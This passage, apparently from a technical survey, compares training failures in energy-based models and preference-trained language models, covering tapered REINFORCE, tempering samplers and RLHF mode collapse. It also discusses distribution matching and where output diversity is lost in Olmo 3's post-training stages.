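Reinforcement learning on old responses has the same weakness, because a response with a negative reward stays in the data however improbable it becomes. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux and colleagues, 2025) gives responses with positive rewards their full weight, but weights those with negative rewards by min(1, π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)), where π_θ is the current policy and μ is the policy that wrote the responses. A response with a negative reward therefore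 contributes less to the gradient as the current policy becomes less likely to produce it.

To see how much these weights matter, suppose an update with full weight lowers a response's log-probability by 1, and the policy starts equal to both μ and the reference model. The table shows the approximate total fall in log-probability.

| Updates | Gradient ascent | NPO with β = 0.1 | Tapered REINFORCE |
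|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 6.9 |

Gradient ascent moves the model in proportion to the number of updates, while the other two methods move it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Those two methods never stop moving the model, but they slow down enough for a developer to end training in time. DPO slows down in the same way on a pair where the same response is always preferred.

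On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the tapered method remained stable without a KL penalty. Using the negative examples gave better accuracy than discarding them, and after several rounds of training, 8-billion-parameter models matched a 70-billion-parameter model. Negative updates are therefore useful as long as their weight shrinks as the response becomes less probable. Gradient gating applies the same principle within DPO.

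### Similar symptoms from different loops

Reconstruction error and the preference gap can both improve while the model gets worse on other states or responses. Reconstruction error depends only on states one step from the data, and the preference gap depends only on the two responses in each pair. Energy penalties and IPO are similar remedies, since both set a finite target for a gap that would otherwise grow without limit.

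The decline has a different cause in offline preference training, where the fixed pairs match the policy less well as training proceeds. In a Boltzmann machine, larger weights slow the chain and make the next gradient worse, so later CD updates can do more harm than earlier ones. A language model can draw exact samples however sharply peaked its distribution becomes, and DPO's updates on a pair shrink as the pair's gap grows.

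A language model can compute the likelihood of a text in one pass, but likelihood is intractable for most EBMs. Useful substitutes for an EBM include the size of the weights, the number of steps before a sampling chain's states stop resembling each other, and the difference in average energy between training and held-out data, in which Z cancels. Decelle and colleagues add the quality of samples from chains started at random, because a low reconstruction error shows at most that the data are stable for a few steps.

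For preference training, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy show whether optimization is working, but the following quantities say more about the model.

| Quantity | Evidence for monitoring it |
|---|---|
| Quality of answers to new prompts, from a judge with no role in training | Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that it fell while training continued to move the policy, and that the loss did not predict it |
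| KL divergence from the reference model | The same experiments found a peak in quality at an intermediate distance, which varied with model size and method |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, tracked separately | Mouiche and Bahi found that both could fall while the gap widened, but a moderate fall can accompany better answers |
| Log-probabilities of unrelated responses and of the most likely tokens | In the same experiments, the former fell sharply under DPO and the latter rose as the gap grew |
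| Lowest token probabilities in rejected responses | A gate that used the tenth percentile protected chosen responses slightly better than one that used the average, a weak result |
| Length of responses | Length explained much of the implicit reward in small models, but correcting for it did not stop the decline |

The first measure is the only one that tests quality directly, but it also takes the most resources. The others can show when to run it. A single evaluation at the end of an epoch is too late for runs with a weak KL constraint, which may have reached their best point three quarters of an epoch earlier.

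## Loss of variety

EBMs and preference-trained language models both lose variety, no longer giving other good answers they once gave. Judges who rate answers one at a time won't notice this. EBMs lose variety because the sampler fails to move between distant groups of outputs. Language models sample exactly, so their loss of variety must have another cause.

### The barrier between clusters

Many data sets fall into clusters with almost nothing in between. A well-trained EBM gives the clusters low energy and the space between them high energy. If a chain can leave its cluster only by a move that raises the energy by 8, it accepts that move with probability exp(−8), or about once in 3,000 attempts.

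Chains therefore tend to stay in the cluster where they started, and training gives the clusters the wrong relative probabilities. This happened when a model trained with persistent chains learned three digits in the wrong proportions.

Parallel tempering runs extra copies of the model with all energies divided by a temperature T. At T = 4, the barrier of 8 shrinks to 2, and the chain crosses about once in seven attempts. Two copies at temperatures T₁ and T₂, in states y₁ and y₂, exchange states with probability

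min(1, exp((1/T₁ − 1/T₂) · (E(y₁) − E(y₂)))).

If T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 4, and the energies are 2 and 4, the exchange succeeds 22 percent of the time. The exchange always succeeds if the hotter copy has the lower energy. So the copy at T = 1 can reach another cluster without climbing the barrier itself.

This works poorly on strongly clustered data, because a whole cluster can vanish abruptly at a certain temperature. The copies just above and below that temperature then have few states in common, so exchanges between them almost always fail. Fixing this takes many copies at intermediate temperatures, each of which adds computation.

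### Tempering along the training path

Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Training and Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, replaced the temperatures with versions of the model saved during training. Clusters separate gradually as a model learns, so neighboring versions overlap. With E_t for the energy at stage t, chains at stages t and t − 1 exchange their states with probability

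min(1, exp([E_t(y_t) − E_{t−1}(y_t)] − [E_t(y_{t−1}) − E_{t−1}(y_{t−1})])).

The earliest version has no separate clusters and is easy to sample. Béreux and colleagues spaced the saved versions so that about a quarter of the exchanges succeeded. They found that any success rate from 20 to 50 percent took about the same total time.

They tested trajectory tempering on models of handwritten zeros and ones, human genetic variants and simulated magnets. Ordinary Gibbs chains rarely changed cluster in 10,000 steps, and would have needed one to ten million steps to sample the clusters in the right proportions. Trajectory tempering crossed between clusters more often than ordinary sampling or parallel tempering on all three data sets, even after counting the steps of every copy. The gain was largest on the genetic data.

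Better sampling of a finished model shows how much weight it gives each cluster but doesn't correct those weights. Béreux and colleagues instead changed the training. They first fitted a simple model that captured only the few main directions in which the data vary, then continued with PCD. This skips the early stage at which clusters first separate and mixing slows sharply. The resulting models gave the clusters the right proportions, unlike models trained from scratch with the same learning rate and number of Gibbs steps. Starting from the simple model made little difference for faces or for the full set of digits, which do not form such isolated clusters.

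Béreux and colleagues also tried Jarzynski weights on the same data sets, and training became unstable on most of them. On strongly clustered data, frequent reweighting leaves too few independent chains.

### A round trip in one transition

Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used tempering during training. They first examined a training failure in a machine small enough for exact calculation, with 10 visible and 100 hidden units. As training went on, the estimates of the negative term got worse, the likelihood fell, and the Gibbs chains took increasingly long to lose the influence of their starting states.

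Sekimoto and Yasuda's method builds on deep tempering, which dates from 2014. Deep tempering stacks smaller machines on top of the one in training, and each learns the hidden states of the machine below it. Neighboring machines exchange states, and a state moves at most one level per transition. Sekimoto and Yasuda's kernel, the rule for a single transition, attempts all the exchanges on the way up, takes a Gibbs step in the smallest machine, and attempts the exchanges again on the way down. If one exchange fails, the others can still succeed.

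Training with three extra machines stayed stable where Gibbs sampling had failed. With fewer machines, the likelihood still declined, but less than before. On five clustered data sets, the kernel's likelihood matched or exceeded that of Gibbs sampling and deep tempering, and its chains changed cluster more often within 100 transitions. On the four data sets small enough to check, the chains' distribution approached the model's distribution faster.

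The largest of these models had only 65 visible units. Each transition also passes through four machines, so compared with Gibbs sampling, the method reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of steps. The results still support the usual diagnosis, because training improved with a sampler that crosses the barrier.

### A narrow target for an exact sampler

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF makes a language model's answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. One possible reason is that the distribution RLHF aims at can itself be narrow. From the formula for the optimal policy, the odds between two responses are

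π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and wrong answers the remaining 0.90, then a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with β = 0.05, almost eliminates the wrong answers. The probabilities of the correct answers rise to about 0.9 and 0.1, and their ratio stays at nine to one for any choice of β.

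The other consequence is that a small β magnifies differences in reward. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by more than 10^43. Reward models rarely give two good answers exactly the same score, so with a small β the optimum can concentrate on one kind of answer because of differences no reader would care about.

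*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can produce, but an answer with odds of one to 10^43 will never appear in practice.

However, a narrow optimum doesn't fully explain the results of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds, yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most of those runs settled on 1, which the reference model favored, and the rest settled on 2. The optimum can't explain a switch to the less likely answer, so the training process must contribute to the collapse.

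If each answer has its own score, a small step along the gradient of the expected reward raises an answer's score in proportion to p · (r − r̄), where p is the answer's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward. In the example where the two correct answers have probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, r̄ is 0.1 and their scores rise in proportion to 0.081 and 0.009, so the more common answer gains nine times as fast. Without a KL penalty, the odds between them grow from 9:1 to about 240:1 by the time 99 percent of the answers are correct, although both earn the same reward. Chance differences between small batches can also push a run toward either answer.

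*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty merely counteracts. In the example, the penalty moves the odds back toward nine to one, but only weakly when β is small.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward. Among the responses above a quality threshold, let z be the one the reference model considers most probable. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

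r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

At β = 0.05, the rarer correct answer earns 1.11 instead of 1, and the optimum gives both answers the same probability. In many runs with this reward, the model learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, the best version gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, and scored higher under a reward model not used in training. On a measure based on the meaning of the text, it did no better than GRPO, and both scored below the original model. This may be partly because the new reward evens out the probabilities of responses rather than ideas. If one idea has 1,000 good wordings and another has 10, giving every wording equal probability makes the first idea 100 times as likely.

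### When raters prefer the typical

The reward may also favor text that was already probable, an explanation Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). Among equally correct answers in a public preference data set, people tended to rate an answer higher if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The paper connects this to findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

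If the reward contains an extra term α · log π_ref(y|x), the optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β),

where r_true is the reward without that term. For two equally good answers at nine to one, α = β = 0.05 squares the odds to 81 to one. At α = 0.1 they reach 729 to one. A slight preference for the typical thus removes the protection that equal rewards would otherwise give to the reference odds. This explanation applies to rewards learned from raters but not to rewards computed by checking an answer.

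### The choice of divergence

Maximizing the RLHF objective minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over responses from the policy π. The forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over responses from the target π*. Textbooks describe reverse KL as seeking a single mode of the target and forward KL as covering all its modes.

Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 0.49 each and a bad answer 0.02, and the policy can take only the two forms in the table.

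| Policy | Probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Even | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Reverse KL favors the concentrated policy, which loses a good answer, while forward KL favors the even one, which gives the bad answer a third of the probability. But a policy that matched the target would have zero divergence in both directions. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that for flexible models the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the optimum of ordinary KL-regularized training is exactly a mixture of two modes, if the reward corrects for how much the reference model underweights each one.

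A different change is to reverse the penalty on distance from the reference model, making it KL(π_ref ‖ π). On responses the reference model can produce, the optimum is then β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal reward again keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that transforming the reward gives the same optimum under the usual penalty. Reversing the penalty therefore amounts to reshaping the reward and does not guarantee variety.

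### Training toward a chosen distribution

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman first define the target as an explicit EBM. Suppose 10 percent of a model's biographies are about women and a developer wants 50 percent. The distribution closest to the original model that meets this condition makes each biography about a woman nine times as likely relative to the other biographies, and leaves relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The policy then learns this distribution by minimizing forward KL, using its own samples weighted by the ratio of target to sampling probability.

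*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that this method performs about as well as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) made its gradients less noisy by adding a baseline, a technique from reinforcement learning. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) extended the method to a family of divergences. None was best for every purpose, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which combines the two directions of KL, often did better than forward KL.

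*MaD-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to outcomes that a computer can count. Suppose the target is heads half the time, but the policy outputs heads 80 percent of the time. The reward that lowers the forward KL divergence is an outcome's target probability divided by its probability under the policy, which is 0.625 for heads and 2.5 for tails. For reverse KL, the reward is the logarithm of that ratio, which is −0.47 for heads and 0.92 for tails. In both cases, training shifts the policy toward tails until heads and tails are equally likely.

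*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes a remedy with the same form as the forward-KL reward. The remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two answers with equal rewards end up equally likely, whatever their relative odds were under the reference model.

Distribution matching can also use example answers instead of a reward. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, call their version energy-based fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the model turns each answer y into a feature vector φ(y), and training matches the average features of the policy's answers to those of the reference answers. A sampled answer ŷ receives the reward

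2 · φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 · φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the policy's other answers).

The second part rewards variety. Suppose half of the reference answers have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), but the policy almost always writes the first kind. An answer of the first kind then earns 1 − 2 = −1 on average, while an answer of the second kind earns 1 − 0 = 1. The rewards become equal when the policy writes both kinds equally often.

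The table shows the best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming questions with reference solutions. Cross-entropy measures how poorly the model predicts held-out solutions, and feature mismatch measures how much the model's own answers differ from those solutions.

| Method | Accuracy, one answer | At least one of 16 correct | Cross-entropy | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
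| Before training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning on unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy but more than doubled the cross-entropy, meaning the model assigned much lower probability to real solutions. Energy-based fine-tuning improved both measures without using the unit tests. Its objective can include a small cross-entropy term, but even without it, cross-entropy was about 0.25, lower than with supervised fine-tuning. Energy-based fine-tuning also had the lowest cross-entropy on translation, at 1.67, compared with 1.78 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.45 for reinforcement learning.

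The name comes from a version with a KL penalty. Its optimum is the reference model multiplied by exp(−energy), where the energy is a weighted sum of the features. Jelassi and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments and never computed the energy. They also trained on reference answers rather than human preferences. Their results show that matching a distribution need not reduce accuracy, but they don't show that it would restore the variety lost in RLHF.

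### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then approximates the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward described human preferences perfectly.

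On this reading, the choice of a target is separate from the method of reaching it. A developer can sample from the same posterior without training, for example by discarding unacceptable responses and drawing new ones. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose parameters are inaccessible.

Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The difference lies mainly in β. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, exp(r₁ − r₂) gives the odds that people prefer one response to another. The update uses those odds as they are when β = 1, but raises them to the twentieth power when β = 0.05, as if twenty independent judges had returned the same verdict. The prior from the original model then does little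 to preserve variety.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence describes training that has converged. In practice, a KL penalty often acts much like early stopping, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A policy stopped early has not reached the posterior, and Bayes' rule does not describe the path toward it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge related gaps in their account, which does not explain why the average reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL during training and gives little guidance on choosing β.

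### Where the variety went in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training after pretraining. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to find where in training variety disappears. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

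| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, caused the largest loss of variety in each of the first two lines. Think learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, learned from broader data and regained a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. This suggests that narrow training data was the main cause at this stage, and a model that learns narrow data accurately will be narrow too.

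The cause of the loss of variety under DPO is harder to identify. The squeezing effect could produce it, and so could preferences for typical text. But language models wrote and judged the responses in the DPO data, so human taste can have had at most an indirect effect.

The optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyze does not directly apply to the reinforcement learning stage, because developers ran it without a KL penalty and based its rewards on checking answers. The stage still removed 37 percent of the base model's variety from Instruct's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, which fits the faster growth of common correct answers. RL-Zero's 93 percent is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because its versions solved only 49 to 61 percent of those problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model. Training that changed accuracy so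 little may have had little chance to reduce variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On a set of short programming tasks, 38 percent of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83 percent remained. In creative writing, variety in meaning fell by 63 percent, but a judge model preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

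When an EBM's chains fail to cross between clusters, longer or better sampling during training lets the model learn all the clusters, because the data contain them in the right proportions. A language model already draws from its own distribution, so this failure explains none of the losses of variety above. Drawing 16,000 answers instead of 16 would measure a narrow policy more precisely but would not broaden it. Restoring variety requires broader data, different rewards, a larger β, or an update that does not favor answers for already being common.
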